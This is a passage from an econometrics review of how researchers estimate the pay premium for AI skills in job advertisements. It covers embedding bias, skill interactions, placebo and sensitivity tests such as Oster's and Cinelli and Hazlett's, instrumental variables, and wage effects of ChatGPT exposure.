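Researchers usually turn each advertisement into an *embedding*, a list of hundreds of numbers that summarises its meaning, so that an algorithm can process it. The models that produce embeddings were usually trained for another purpose, such as predicting missing words. Shimizu (2026), in *Econometrics with Pre-Trained Embeddings for Unstructured Data*, shows that this can bias the estimate if the original training did not depend on the information that matters for the new question. In a simulation with a true effect of 0.5, the estimates centred on 0.5 when the original task depended strongly on that information, but missed it noticeably when the task depended on it only weakly.

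For example, an embedding might treat "lead a team of two" and "lead a team of twenty" as almost the same. If job advertisements that list AI skills are more often for the larger team, the estimated AI premium will include part of the pay for managing twenty people.

Shimizu proposes a test that repeats the analysis with several versions of an embedding model, trained for the same task from different random starting points. If the estimates differ by more than chance would allow, that is evidence that the embeddings are unsuitable. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are suitable, because every version may lose the same information. For example, if all the versions fail to distinguish the two team sizes, they will all produce the same wrong premium.

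Text can also contain too much information. If "up to £90,000" remains in the advertisement, the algorithm can predict pay almost perfectly, leaving little for AI skills to explain. Descriptions of seniority, such as "reports to the board", are useful controls unless the employer made the post more senior because it needed AI skills, in which case they are bad controls.

The text may also reveal the AI requirement after the researcher deletes the obvious terms. An advertisement that mentions neural networks and model training is almost certainly for an AI job. Such advertisements receive little weight in double machine learning, as do firms that post almost only AI jobs in a regression with firm fixed effects. One advertisement with a 50% predicted probability of requiring AI skills has as much weight, on average, as 25 advertisements with a probability of 99%.

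Some advertisements have a high predicted probability of listing AI skills but list none. Their AI residuals are large, so they strongly affect the estimate, although some of the employers may have taken the skills for granted. A researcher should read a sample of these advertisements before trusting the result.

A general-purpose language model asked what a job should pay is biased in a different way from an algorithm trained on actual advertisements. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares language models' pay predictions with pay in American administrative records. In 495 closely matched pairs of jobs, the AI job paid 2.7% more than the other. But changing only the job title, from the ordinary one to the AI one, raised the models' predictions by 10.2%.

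The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for AI jobs and 3.5% for the matched jobs. Subtracting these predictions from actual pay would make AI jobs seem to pay about 7 log points less than the matched jobs, when they actually paid 2.7% more. That 2.7% gap is another small premium from a close comparison, but matching on an official wage level may have removed some of the difference in pay.

### Do skills pay more in combination?

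Even a good estimate of the average AI premium may not apply to someone with an unusual set of skills. Stephany and Teutloff (2022) argue in *What is the Price of a Skill?* that a skill's value depends on the skills people can combine it with. They studied 49,884 projects that 25,170 American freelancers completed through an online platform between 2014 and 2022. AI skills had an average premium of 21%, compared with 8% for all skills. The premium was 40% for machine learning, 14% for data analysis and 8% for Python, which they count as an AI skill.

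These premiums come from 962 separate regressions, one for each skill. Each regression controlled for the year, the broad type of work and the freelancer's experience, but not for the other skills in the project. This is the raw comparison from the Python example with a few controls added. If most machine learning projects also need Python and cloud computing, the 40% premium also includes pay for those skills.

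Stephany and Teutloff then drew a network that links skills used in the same projects. Skills with more neighbours, more varied neighbours and better-paid neighbours had higher premiums. Stephany and Teutloff call this complementarity, but the link with better-paid neighbours would exist even if the skills' separate effects on pay just added up. In the Python example, AI looks valuable mainly because it usually comes with Python. Stephany and Teutloff calculated the neighbours' premiums only from projects that did not involve the skill in question, but this does not solve the problem, because Python is worth 0.20 even in jobs without AI, and the raw AI premium still includes pay for Python.

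Stephany and Teutloff also found that skills were worth more to freelancers from other fields. Software and technology skills were seven times as valuable to marketing workers as to technology workers, and ten times as valuable to finance and legal workers. This is closer to what economists mean by complementarity. But almost every project of a technology worker involves technology skills, so the premium for one of these skills is mostly measured against projects that use the others. For a marketing worker, it is measured against ordinary marketing projects. The skill could therefore look far more valuable to the marketing worker even if both freelancers charged the same for it. They acknowledge that their design does not establish causation.

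Xiang reached an apparently opposite conclusion with the Chinese advertisements. A single regression included AI, programming, data engineering and cloud skills, along with interactions between them. The results include five of the six pairwise interactions, omitting data engineering with cloud, and all five are negative. The table gives the premiums in log points and, in the last two columns, as percentages of pay.

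| Pair of skills | Sum of the two premiums | Premium for the pair | Sum, in per cent | Pair, in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and programming | 61 | 56 | 72% | 76% |
| AI and data engineering | 59 | 48 | 69% | 62% |
| AI and cloud | 41 | 31 | 47% | 36% |
| Programming and data engineering | 56 | 33 | 64% | 39% |
| Programming and cloud | 37 | 28 | 42% | 32% |

AI and programming together add less to pay than the sum of their separate premiums when measured in log points, but slightly more when measured in yuan. This can happen because premiums that add in logs multiply in money. If a £30 job pays £3 more for AI, £6 more for Python and £9 more for both, the premiums add up exactly in pounds, but the interaction in logs is about −0.015. The other four pairs add less than the sum of their separate premiums on both scales.

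Xiang's explanation is that the skills cover some of the same tasks, so an employer gains less from the second skill than from the first. Programming and data engineering appear together most often and have the largest shortfall, which fits this explanation. But AI and cloud skills appear together least often, and their shortfall is about twice that of AI and programming.

The skill lists may create some of the overlap. Docker and Kubernetes, two tools for running software, are on both the programming list and the cloud list, so an advertisement that asks only for Docker counts as asking for two skills, although the employer is paying for one. This double counting explains part of the smaller premium for programming and cloud together.

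Negative interactions could also arise if jobs that require several skills are different kinds of jobs from the rest. Xiang tested this by adding fixed effects for the 200 most common job categories, and the results hardly changed. Broad differences between occupations are therefore unlikely to explain the interactions, but differences in pay between firms or levels of seniority still might.

Much of the conflict between the two studies comes from their definitions. Stephany and Teutloff measured whether a valuable skill tends to appear with other valuable skills, while Xiang measured whether two skills together pay more than their sum. Both results can be true. If jobs with AI and Python in the invented example paid 3.62 instead of 3.66, the interaction would be −0.03, but the raw AI gap would still be 0.183 because AI would still usually appear with Python.

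Differences between the markets may also affect the results. A client on a freelance platform can hire one person to write code and another to design a logo, so skills are easier to buy separately there than in ordinary employment. A company that hires a permanent employee pays for all of their skills, even if some go unused for most of the week, and may offer little extra for a second skill. Running Xiang's regression on the freelance projects would show how much of the difference comes from the market and how much from the method.

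### Judgement, leadership and other human skills

We can also compare advertisements that all ask for AI skills and differ only in their other requirements. *Complement or substitute?* (Mäkelä, Bone and colleagues, 2024) does this with a sample of about 10 million American advertisements from 2018 to 2024. AI advertisements were more likely than others to ask for analytical thinking, technical proficiency, self-efficiency (which includes self-motivation), teamwork and resilience. They were no more likely to ask for ethics or digital literacy.

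Among the AI advertisements, those that asked for resilience offered about 5% more pay. None of the other six skill groups had a detectable premium. The resilience result is hard to interpret because tactfulness accounts for more than half of that group's mentions across the whole sample. Employers may ask for tact mainly in jobs that involve important clients, and pay more for those jobs anyway. Mäkelä and colleagues also describe premiums in management and in business and finance, but these come from simple salary comparisons because the samples were too small for a regression.

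These findings suggest that human skills account for less of the AI premium than technical skills. In Xiang's data, programming is worth 29 log points and appears in roughly 60% of AI advertisements, compared with about 11% of all advertisements. There is no evidence of extra pay for teamwork or analytical thinking, perhaps partly because these phrases are so common that they provide little information about the job.

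The skills that employers request alongside AI are also changing. Feimi, Gathmann and colleagues (2026), in *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms*, studied 75 million advertisements from Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg between 2018 and 2023. They used a language model to extract the skills requested and measured how exposed each occupation was to advances in AI. As exposure rose, employers became more likely to request AI, data or prediction skills together with judgement, decision-making or leadership. The average yearly increase in exposure made this combination 3.6% more frequent.

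Judgement, decision-making and leadership did not become clearly more common on their own in these occupations, and demand for social skills fell by about 2.5% a year. This is compatible with the American finding on teamwork, because Feimi and colleagues followed occupations over time, while Mäkelä and colleagues compared AI advertisements with other advertisements.

The results of Feimi and colleagues affect how we should read trends in the AI premium, although they did not study pay. Suppose leadership is worth 10 log points and the share of AI advertisements that ask for it rises from 35% to 55%, while the share among other advertisements stays the same. Unless the regression controls for leadership, the measured AI premium rises by 2 log points even if employers pay the same for AI skills as before.

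## Testing whether hidden differences could explain the remaining premium

In the running example, an AI premium of 0.13 in log pay remains after the controls, but 0.08 of it reflects better workers rather than the AI skill. A researcher cannot observe this split, but can look for signs of hidden differences and calculate how large they would have to be to explain the whole premium.

### Computers and pencils

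Economists faced the same problem when computers arrived in offices. In *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, Krueger (1993) used a large American household survey that asked workers in 1984 and 1989 whether they used a computer at work. He concluded that those who did earned 10% to 15% more than similar workers who didn't. In the 1991 working-paper version, the raw gap in hourly pay for 1989 was 32.5 log points. Controlling for education, experience, sex, union membership and other personal characteristics reduced it to 18.8, and adding eight broad occupations reduced it to 16.2. In the regression without occupations, a year of schooling was worth 7.5 log points, so using a computer seemed to be worth as much as two and a half years of school.

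Krueger suspected that employers gave computers to their more able workers, and he tested this in several ways. If computer use were only a sign of ability, people who used computers at home should also have earned much more. Those who used one only at home earned 7.0 log points more than people who used none, compared with 17.7 for those who used one only at work. Among secretaries alone, the premium was still 9.3 log points. But e-mail had the highest premium of any computer use, which Krueger attributed to senior executives using it. Part of the premium for computer use in general could have the same explanation.

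DiNardo and Pischke (1997) tested this suspicion in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, using three German surveys from 1979, 1985/86 and 1991/92 that recorded the tools people worked with. The German computer premium was very similar to the American one, with a raw gap of 28.8 log points in 1991/92. In separate regressions, they also found large premiums for using calculators, telephones, and pens or pencils, and for sitting down at work. Employers don't pay extra for the ability to use a pencil. Pencil use and sitting were more common in better-paid jobs, and the control variables had not removed the difference.

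Many economists took this as evidence that the computer premium was spurious. In *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited*, Spitz-Oener (2007) objects that the pencil result is only suggestive. It shows that the regression doesn't remove all selection, but computer skills could still have raised wages too. She repeated the comparison with the 1998/99 survey and got very different results for computers and pencils.

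| Controls | Computer premium, in log points | Pencil premium, in log points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 5.7 |
| Personal characteristics | 18.2 | 3.3 |
| Tasks at work as well | 12.3 | 1.6 (indistinguishable from zero) |
| Employer characteristics, region and 77 occupations as well | 7.6 | 0.5 (indistinguishable from zero) |

The absence of a pencil premium is weaker support for the computer premium than it looks. In 1979, computer users and pencil users had similar jobs, such as office worker, technician and sales clerk. By 1998/99, according to Spitz-Oener, pencil users were more often mechanics, electricians, masons or nurses. Pencil use no longer marked the jobs that computer users did, so its lack of a premium is little help in judging whether computer users were more able in ways the survey missed.

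### A placebo test for AI skills

A pencil premium is an example of a placebo test, which applies the same method to something that should have no effect. For AI skills, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Before looking at pay, choose several requirements that almost any applicant could meet, such as using e-mail, joining video calls or sitting at a desk for long periods.
2. Keep those that appear in the same kinds of firms and job titles as AI skills.
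3. Remove the advertisements that list AI skills. Otherwise, a placebo that often appears alongside AI skills will pick up some of what employers pay for them.
4. Run the original regression on the remaining advertisements, with the placebo in place of the AI variable and every control unchanged.

Suppose the AI premium from the original regression is 13 log points, as in the running example.

| Placebo premium | What it would mean |
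|---|---|
| Close to zero, with a small margin of error | The controls deal with the differences that these requirements pick up. Differences found only in AI jobs could remain. |
| About 8 log points | Hidden differences are affecting pay, and probably account for part of the AI premium too. |
| 13 log points or more | Hidden differences could account for the whole AI premium, but the skill could still be worth something. |
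| Clearly negative | The requirement probably marks junior jobs, so it is a poor placebo. |
| Any size, with a large margin of error | The test is uninformative. |

Negative results are more likely with advertisements than with surveys. The German surveys asked every worker about pencils, but employers choose whether to mention e-mail in an advertisement and may do so mainly for junior office jobs. Using several placebos makes it easier to notice if one gives an unusual result.

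Subtracting the placebo premium from the AI premium gives the value of the skill only if the hidden differences are equally large in both comparisons. In the running example, better workers account for 0.08 of the AI premium and the skill itself accounts for the other 0.05. If the difference in ability is half as large for advertisements that mention video calls, the placebo premium is 0.04 and subtraction gives 0.09 for the AI skill. If the difference is one and a half times as large, the placebo premium is 0.12 and subtraction gives 0.01.

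Bone and colleagues estimated premiums for AI and green skills with the same method. Green skills had no significant premium, so the method does not produce a premium for every skill in a fashionable field. But this is not a placebo test, because green skills may make workers more productive and may appear in quite different jobs. The size of the AI premium suggests that hidden differences remain. It was 23 log points, compared with 13 for a master's degree, and it is hard to believe that any one of 157 AI skills, some of which take weeks to learn, is worth more than a master's degree by itself.

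### Using the visible controls to estimate the hidden bias

Poor controls can leave a biased estimate almost unchanged, so the stability that researchers often cite is not enough to make an estimate trustworthy. Krueger also studied 4,684 young Americans who had finished high school but gone no further. Adding their test scores, school grades and parents' education left the computer premium at 11 log points. But all the variables together explained only 10% of the variation in pay, and higher test scores went with slightly lower pay. Such weak measures of ability could hardly have changed the estimate, even if differences in ability explained the premium.

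Oster (2019), in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*, therefore combines the change in the estimate with the change in R-squared, the share of the variation in pay that a regression explains. A 2016 manuscript of the paper gives a simple approximation:

adjusted premium ≈ b_long − k × (b_short − b_long) × (R_max − R_long) / (R_long − R_short)

Here b_short and R_short are the estimate and R-squared without controls, and b_long and R_long are the same with controls. R_max is the R-squared the regression would have if it also included all relevant hidden factors. It can be below 1 because some variation in pay is random or due to errors in the data. k, which Oster calls delta, is the importance of hidden factors relative to observed ones. When k is 1, hidden factors that explain a given amount of the variation in pay are as closely related to the AI requirement as observed factors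 that explain the same amount.

In the running example, suppose that controls for the firm, other skills and seniority raise R-squared from 0.05 to 0.70 while they lower the premium from 0.30 to 0.13. If R_max is 0.91 and k is 1, the adjusted premium is:

0.13 − 1 × (0.30 − 0.13) × (0.91 − 0.70) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.13 − 0.055 = 0.075

The calculation assumes that hidden factors reduce the premium in proportion to the variation in pay they explain. The controls explained 65 percentage points of that variation and removed 0.17 from the premium, so hidden factors that explain another 21 points should remove about 0.055. They would have to be about 1.5 times as important as the observed factors to lower the remaining premium from 0.13 to its true value of 0.05 (0.08 / 0.055), and 2.4 times as important to lower it to zero (0.13 / 0.055).

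The maximum of 0.91 follows a rule of thumb that R_max is 1.3 times R_long. Oster chose 1.3 because at least 90% of the results in a sample of randomised experiments would pass the test at that level, compared with about 45% of the non-randomised results she examined. The rule says nothing about job advertisements in particular. Changing R_max and k gives very different premiums for the same data:

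| R_max | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11.7 log points | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.8 |
| 0.91 | 10.3 log points | 7.5 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1.00 | 9.1 log points | 5.2 | 1.2 | −2.7 |

Krueger's computer premium shows how much the choice of R_max matters. His 1989 estimate fell from 32.5 log points without controls to 18.8 with controls for personal characteristics, while R-squared rose from 0.082 to 0.451. Under the 1.3 rule with k equal to 1, the adjusted premium is 13.8 log points, and hidden factors would have to be 3.7 times as important as the observed ones to eliminate it. The premium would therefore have passed this test easily, even though a similar premium for using pencils later called it into question. If R_max is 1 instead, the adjusted premium is −1.6 log points.

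### Why the data cannot check the assumptions

Both k and R_max depend on factors that nobody recorded, so no regression on the same advertisements can estimate them. Oster argues that k is unlikely to exceed 1, because researchers usually collect the most important controls first. She tested this with American survey data on education and wages. She constructed wages with a known return to education, then left out different sets of family characteristics. The average k was 0.55, and 86% of the values lay between 0 and 1. Of the 28 cases above 1, 92% left out the mother's or father's education, which were among the most important controls.

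Vacancy data resemble those exceptions. The quality of the person an employer hopes to hire may be the most important influence on pay within a firm and job title, and advertisements record it badly. This is why k is about 1.5 in the running example. A researcher who assumed that k was at most 1 would report a range of 0.075 to 0.13, which does not include the true value.

The result also depends on which observed factors the researcher compares with the hidden ones. Firm fixed effects may explain much of the variation in pay, but they measure differences between employers, and there is no reason to expect hiring standards within a firm to follow the same pattern. With Oster's method, a researcher can include firm fixed effects in both regressions, so that only the other controls serve as a guide to the hidden factors. In the running example, the premium with firm fixed effects alone is 0.20.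 If R-squared at that stage is 0.50, the adjusted premium becomes 0.13 − 0.07 × 0.21 / 0.20, or 0.057, instead of 0.075.

The approximation also requires each control's relationship with the AI requirement to be proportional to its relationship with pay. Oster considers exact proportionality very unlikely when there are several controls, and recommends the full method for final estimates. That method solves a cubic equation with up to three solutions, so the same data and k can be consistent with several premiums.

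*The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* (Masten and Poirier, 2022) shows that an estimate can jump from positive to negative without passing through zero. This undermines the most common way of reporting the results, which is to give the value of k at which the effect would be exactly zero and treat anything above 1 as reassuring. In data on social capital and the rise of the Nazi party, that value was −32, which suggests an extremely robust result. Yet the data were already consistent with an effect of the opposite sign at a k of only 0.586.

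Masten and Poirier prove that such a reversal is always possible at a k of 1 or less, unless the researcher also limits how large the hidden bias can be. That limit is another assumption the researcher has to defend. A study that reported only the 2.4 from the running example would therefore overstate how robust its result is. Masten and Poirier recommend reporting every premium consistent with a range of values of k, and the value of k at which the sign could change.

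### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

*Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) proposes a measure that doesn't require hidden factors to resemble the observed ones. This measure, the robustness value, is a percentage. If hidden factors explain less than that percentage of the variation that the existing controls leave unexplained, both in pay and in whether an advertisement asks for AI skills, they cannot eliminate the premium.

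The calculation uses two numbers that regression software normally reports, the t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) and the degrees of freedom (roughly the number of advertisements minus the number of coefficients):

f = t-value / √(degrees of freedom)

robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

A very large sample reduces the role of chance but does not protect against hidden differences. If the premium of 0.13 came from a regression with a million degrees of freedom and had a standard error of 0.00325, its t-value would be 40, which is very strong evidence that the gap is not due to chance. But f would be only 0.04, and the robustness value would be 3.9%. The computer premium of 18.8 log points had a lower t-value of 23.1 in a sample of about 13,400 workers, but its robustness value is higher, at 18%.

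A factor can still eliminate the premium if only one of its two relationships exceeds the robustness value. Worker quality may be such a factor, because it probably has a strong relationship with pay. Cinelli and Hazlett give a formula for the bias in such cases:

bias = standard error × √(P × A / (1 − A) × degrees of freedom)

P is the share of the remaining variation in pay that the hidden factor explains, and A is the share of the remaining variation in the AI requirement that it explains. If P is 30% and A is 0.1%, the bias is 0.056 and the premium falls from 0.13 to 0.074. In the extreme case where P is 100%, an A of 0.16% is enough to eliminate the premium.

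These percentages look negligible only because AI advertisements are rare. If 1% of advertisements ask for AI skills, even a substantial difference in hiring standards, such as the 0.4 standard deviations in ability from the running example, corresponds to an A of less than 0.2%.

A researcher must judge separately how strong the hidden factor is, because the measure does not show this. One way is to compare it with an observed variable, for example by arguing that unrecorded worker quality is no more closely related to AI requirements than required experience is. The researcher has to base this argument on knowledge of how employers recruit. Cinelli and Hazlett provide formal limits for the comparison, because an observed variable's estimated strength can be misleading when the regression omits something important.

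### Which test addresses which threat

| Threat | Placebo requirements | Oster's method | Cinelli and Hazlett's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers seek better workers for many office and technical jobs | Can detect it | Estimates the bias if k and R_max are right | Gives the strength needed to eliminate the premium |
| Employers seek better workers only for AI jobs | Cannot detect it | Estimates the bias if k and R_max are right | Gives the strength needed to eliminate the premium |
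| Unrecorded seniority or differences between teams | Can detect it if the placebo appears in the same senior jobs or teams | More plausible if the controls include related information, such as experience | Gives the strength needed to eliminate the premium |
| Missing pay or wrongly classified advertisements | Not designed for it | Not designed for it | Not designed for it |
| Controls that are themselves effects of the AI skill | Not designed for it | Not designed for it | Not designed for it |

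No study of the AI premium in job advertisements seems to have reported a placebo test, an adjustment by Oster's method or a robustness value. Oster's method is common elsewhere in economics, where Masten and Poirier counted 23 papers that used it formally in the top five journals between 2019 and 2021. In political science, Cinelli and Hazlett found a formal sensitivity analysis in only four of 64 non-experimental causal studies published in leading journals in 2017.

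Readers can run some of these checks from published tables. They can usually approximate the robustness value well from the t-value and the number of advertisements, and they can calculate Oster's approximation from the estimates and R-squared with and without controls. A placebo test requires the advertisements themselves, so researchers with access to the data are best placed to add one.

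## Using technology shocks and instruments

A good instrument can remove hidden differences, whereas a sensitivity test only shows how strong they would have to be to explain the AI premium. An instrument changes the demand for AI skills and affects pay only through that demand. One candidate is a new technology that makes the skills useful in some jobs but not in others.

### How an instrument works

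Suppose that a free program for analysing photographs comes out. Motor insurers handle many photographs of damaged cars, so some of them start asking claims analysts for machine learning. Travel insurers handle few photographs and carry on as before. Previously, both kinds of insurer paid analysts the same, and 10% of each group's advertisements asked for machine learning. Afterwards, the share is 30% for motor insurers and still 10% for travel insurers, and average log pay is 0.01 higher at motor insurers. The estimated effect is the difference in log pay divided by the difference in requirements:

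effect of an AI requirement = 0.01 / (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.05

The calculation compares all the motor insurers' advertisements with all the travel insurers', rather than advertisements that ask for machine learning with those that don't. So it doesn't matter if the best-paying companies within each group are the ones that ask for the skill.

The result is correct only under two conditions. First, the instrument must change how many jobs require AI skills. Researchers check this in the *first stage*, a regression of the AI requirement on the instrument. They usually want its F-statistic, which measures the strength of the evidence for this relationship, to exceed 10. Second, the instrument must have no other connection with pay, and no statistical test can fully establish this. Suppose the program also makes all motor claims analysts more productive, including those who know no machine learning,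 and raises their pay by another 0.01. The difference in pay then becomes 0.02, which doubles the estimate to 0.10. A small side effect causes a large error because the formula divides it by the difference in requirements, which is also small.

An instrument cannot separate the effect of the skill from the effect of anything else that changes with it. In the running example, the AI skill is worth 0.05 and employers' higher standards for AI jobs add 0.08. If motor insurers raise their standards whenever they add machine learning to an advertisement, average pay differs by 0.20 × 0.13 = 0.026. Dividing by 0.20 gives an estimate of 0.13 instead of 0.05.

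Even a valid instrument gives the effect only for jobs whose requirements it changed. Among motor insurers, 10% of jobs would require machine learning even without the program, 70% still don't require it, and 20% require it because of the program. Only that 20% contributes to the difference in pay. The estimate would be 0.05 even if machine learning added 0.30 to log pay in the specialist jobs that would require it anyway. This reasoning assumes that the program led no insurer to drop the requirement.

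### Breakthrough patents

Koll and colleagues looked for such a shock in patents, reasoning that technological breakthroughs are hard to foresee and so should be unrelated to earlier trends in pay. They scored American patents from 2010 to 2016 by their abstracts, giving high scores to those that differed from earlier patents but resembled patents from the next five years, and counted the top 10% as breakthroughs. They then turned the abstracts and Lightcast's descriptions of skills into embeddings, and linked a skill to a patent if the two were similar enough. The instrument for each advertisement is the number of breakthrough patents linked to the skills it lists.

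This number strongly predicts whether an advertisement asks for a new skill, one that was almost absent in 2010 and 2011. The skills in the average advertisement have links to 45 breakthrough patents, compared with 137 in advertisements that ask for a new skill. The F-statistics range from 97 to 1,391. The estimated premiums for new skills, in log points, are far above the ordinary ones:

| What the regression holds fixed | Ordinary estimate | Patent instrument | Patents weighted by citations |
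|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, occupation and county, each by year | 4.3 | 22.0 | 48.1 |
| Firm by year, and each combination of occupation, industry, county and year | 2.3 | 10.6 | 48.7 |

The instrumental estimates range from 11% to 63%. Koll and colleagues give two reasons why they exceed the ordinary regression estimates. First, the instrument gives more weight to skills close to the technological frontier, which pay more. In an ordinary regression, new skills without a link to a breakthrough patent had a premium of 4% to 6%, while the premium was about 8% for two linked skills and above 12% for seven or more. Second, mistakes in identifying new skills shrink the ordinary estimates.

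Neither reason seems large enough. Fewer than 1% of advertisements with new skills list five or more linked to a breakthrough, so extra weight on those advertisements could hardly produce a premium of 25%, let alone 63%. Mistakes alone could shrink a premium of 22 log points to 4.3 only if the share of jobs that really need a new skill were just about 19 percentage points higher among advertisements that list one than among the rest. Such mistakes can also inflate an instrumental estimate. If a skill list missed half of the insurers' machine learning requirements, the measured difference in requirements would be 0.10 instead of 0.20, and the estimate would be twice the true effect.

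A more likely explanation is that the instrument fails the second condition. The patents are older than the advertisements, but employers still choose which skills to list. An advertisement that lists Python, cloud computing and robotics will normally be linked to more patents than one that lists spreadsheets and filing, and it would probably offer higher pay even without a new skill. The regression controls only for the number of skills, so it has the same problem with skill bundles as an ordinary comparison of advertisements. The division in the formula can also magnify the error.

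Breakthroughs could also raise pay directly. An advance in image recognition may make experienced radiologists more productive, whether or not their employer asks for a new skill. Comparing workers at the same firm in the same year removes pay rises that everyone at a hospital receives, but not those that only radiologists receive.

One test of the instrument would use only advertisements that list no new skill. If patents affect pay only through new skills, the advertisements in this group with more patent links should not offer higher pay. There would be plenty of data, since 88% of all advertisements list at least one skill linked to a breakthrough patent. Until the instrument passes a test like this, the ordinary estimates are the safer guide. The instrumental estimates also cover every kind of new skill, with no separate figure for AI.

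### Demand for AI skills in other places

The link between pay and AI hiring in a worker's own labour market is hard to interpret because each affects the other. High pay attracts skilled workers, which may encourage firms to adopt AI, but it also makes hiring more expensive. *AI in Demand* (Storm, Gonschor and Schmidt, 2025) therefore uses demand for AI skills elsewhere in Germany as an instrument. For an accountant in Leipzig, the instrument is the share of accounting vacancies that list AI skills, averaged across all German commuting areas except Leipzig's.

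The study identified AI skills in 7.7 million vacancies from 2017 to 2023 and matched the results by occupation, commuting area and year to social security records for a 2% sample of workers. The data therefore show the demand for AI skills in each worker's occupation and area, but not whether the worker had those skills. The regressions include worker fixed effects, which compare each person's earnings in different years.

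National demand for an occupation can still rise for reasons that affect pay directly. If companies across Germany need more software developers, developers' pay and AI vacancies may both rise, including in areas other than the worker's own. Later demand cannot cause earlier earnings, so Storm and colleagues tested for this problem by checking whether AI demand in 2017 to 2021 predicted earnings five years earlier. It did, but this false effect disappeared when they allowed pay to change from year to year separately for each broad occupational group.

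Adding those controls also eliminated the main result. The estimated increase in annual earnings from a doubling of the share of AI vacancies fell from 0.7–0.8% to 0.01%, with a margin of error of about 0.04 percentage points. The first-stage F-statistic was still about 1,300, so a weak instrument does not explain the lack of an effect.

The average effect combines gains for some workers with losses for others. A doubling of AI demand raised earnings by 0.65%, or €403 a year, for workers in "expert" jobs, the most complex of four levels in the German classification. These workers made up about a sixth of the sample. Workers at the lower levels lost up to 0.3%. When Storm and colleagues grouped workers by earnings, the bottom tenth lost 3.9% of their earnings and eight days of work a year, while the top tenth gained 2.5% and five days. They call the results by earnings group only suggestive.

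They also found gains of 0.6% in occupations that mainly involve analysis and 0.4% in those that mainly involve dealing with people, and losses in manual occupations. These estimates are less reliable than those for experts because they leave out the occupation-by-year controls that the earlier test showed were necessary.

AI skills could still be valuable even if the average effect is zero, because few vacancies asked for them. The share was about 0.6% of vacancies around the average worker, so doubling it adds six in every thousand. Even if AI jobs paid 20% more and another 0.6% of all workers moved into them, average earnings would rise by only about 0.12%. The actual effect would be smaller, because vacancies are a fraction of all jobs. The study also covers the kinds of AI that existed before ChatGPT, since German employers rarely asked for generative AI skills during the study period.

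*AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (Fang, Lin and Liu, 2026) found higher wages in Chinese cities with more AI vacancies, but did not use an instrument. It matched the number of AI vacancies in each city to 6,905 wage records from a national household survey in 2016, 2018, 2020 and 2022. An extra 1,000 AI vacancies in a city was associated with 0.19% higher wages. The association was 0.46% for women and undetectable for men. Women's gains were mostly in service, clerical and production jobs, so few of the women who gained can have been AI specialists.

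Fang and colleagues controlled for lasting differences between cities, national changes over time and trends within each province, but a local boom could still have increased both AI hiring and wages. A German-style control for each city in each year is impossible here because it would absorb the measure of AI demand. Using the previous year's vacancies gave similar but less precise results, which a boom lasting several years could also explain. Fang and colleagues therefore describe their findings as associations.

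They also report that wages rose with AI hiring in China's main AI centres but not elsewhere. The estimate for other cities was larger, at 2.1% per 1,000 vacancies compared with 0.42% in the main centres, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so the data do not show that workers outside the main centres gained less.

### The release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which gives researchers an exact date for a large change in technology. The simplest design compares the AI premium before and after that date. *Pay and Beyond* shows an increase, but the pay-transparency laws of that winter may explain part of it. Interest rates were also rising, companies were adjusting their workforces after the pandemic, and remote work had changed where people could do some jobs.

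Since ChatGPT became available to everyone at once, there is no group of workers without access to compare with. Most studies instead compare occupations by their exposure to AI, usually the share of their tasks that AI could do or speed up. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) describes the assumption behind this design with an equation:

log(AI capability) = occupation's own level + change common to all occupations + κ × exposed × after release

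Here "exposed" and "after release" each equal 1 or 0, and κ is the improvement in AI for highly exposed occupations beyond any improvement for the others. If pay falls by 2% in less exposed occupations and by 7% in highly exposed ones, the design gives an effect of about −5%, whatever caused the 2% fall. The model in *Practice Makes Perfect* doesn't predict whether exposure raises or lowers pay, because AI can make workers more productive but can also replace them.

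The design works only if pay in the two groups would have moved in parallel without ChatGPT. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) challenges this assumption. It compares 2021 and 2022 graduates with 2013 to 2020 graduates at the same number of months after graduation. If exposed jobs were already getting worse before ChatGPT's release, as the paper's title states, a before-and-after comparison will count part of that older decline as an effect of ChatGPT.

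### Lower pay in exposed jobs, higher pay for AI skills

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on exposure and pay. It compares a job at the 90th percentile of exposure with one at the 10th in American industries that rely on office and knowledge work, such as finance, information and professional services. In government data, median hourly pay fell 4.9% more in the highly exposed job between 2022 and 2025. In data from Revelio, which collects professional profiles and job advertisements, posted wages had fallen 8.7% more by the first half of 2026, and starting wages 10.8% more.

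The researchers accounted for several of the other changes since 2022. In the Revelio data, they compared jobs within the same firm and year, which removes the effect of interest rates on the firm as a whole. They also controlled for local conditions and for how often each occupation's advertisements had offered remote work before ChatGPT. Pay in more and less exposed jobs had moved together from 2018 to 2022. This is reassuring, but the results conflict with the research on graduates, which suggests that the answer may depend on which workers and outcomes a study examines.

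The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The average decline in the government data shrinks by almost three-quarters if the regression drops the weights that make jobs with different exposure more comparable. In the Revelio data, the average decline in starting wages more than halves if small groups of workers count as much as large ones. Changes in workers' education and experience explain little of the decline.

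Employment did not fall detectably, but the yearly rate at which workers in exposed jobs moved to other employers fell by 2.8 percentage points, or 29%. With fewer outside offers, workers have less power to demand a raise. Pay fell most in junior positions, including those held by people over 40.

*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) also finds that exposure lowered pay. In Beijing, exposure was associated with higher pay where few people competed for each job and lower pay where competition was intense.

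These results do not mean that AI skills lower pay. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín also found that workers who listed generative AI skills on their profiles had starting wages about 8% to 9% higher than other workers in the same firm, occupation and city. Yet pay was lower where a larger share of the workforce listed such skills. The following invented example shows how both can be true. Before ChatGPT, every analyst in an exposed occupation earns £40,000. Afterwards, those without AI skills earn £36,000 and those with them earn £39,000. If one analyst in five has the skills:

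average pay = 0.8 × £36,000 + 0.2 × £39,000 = £36,600

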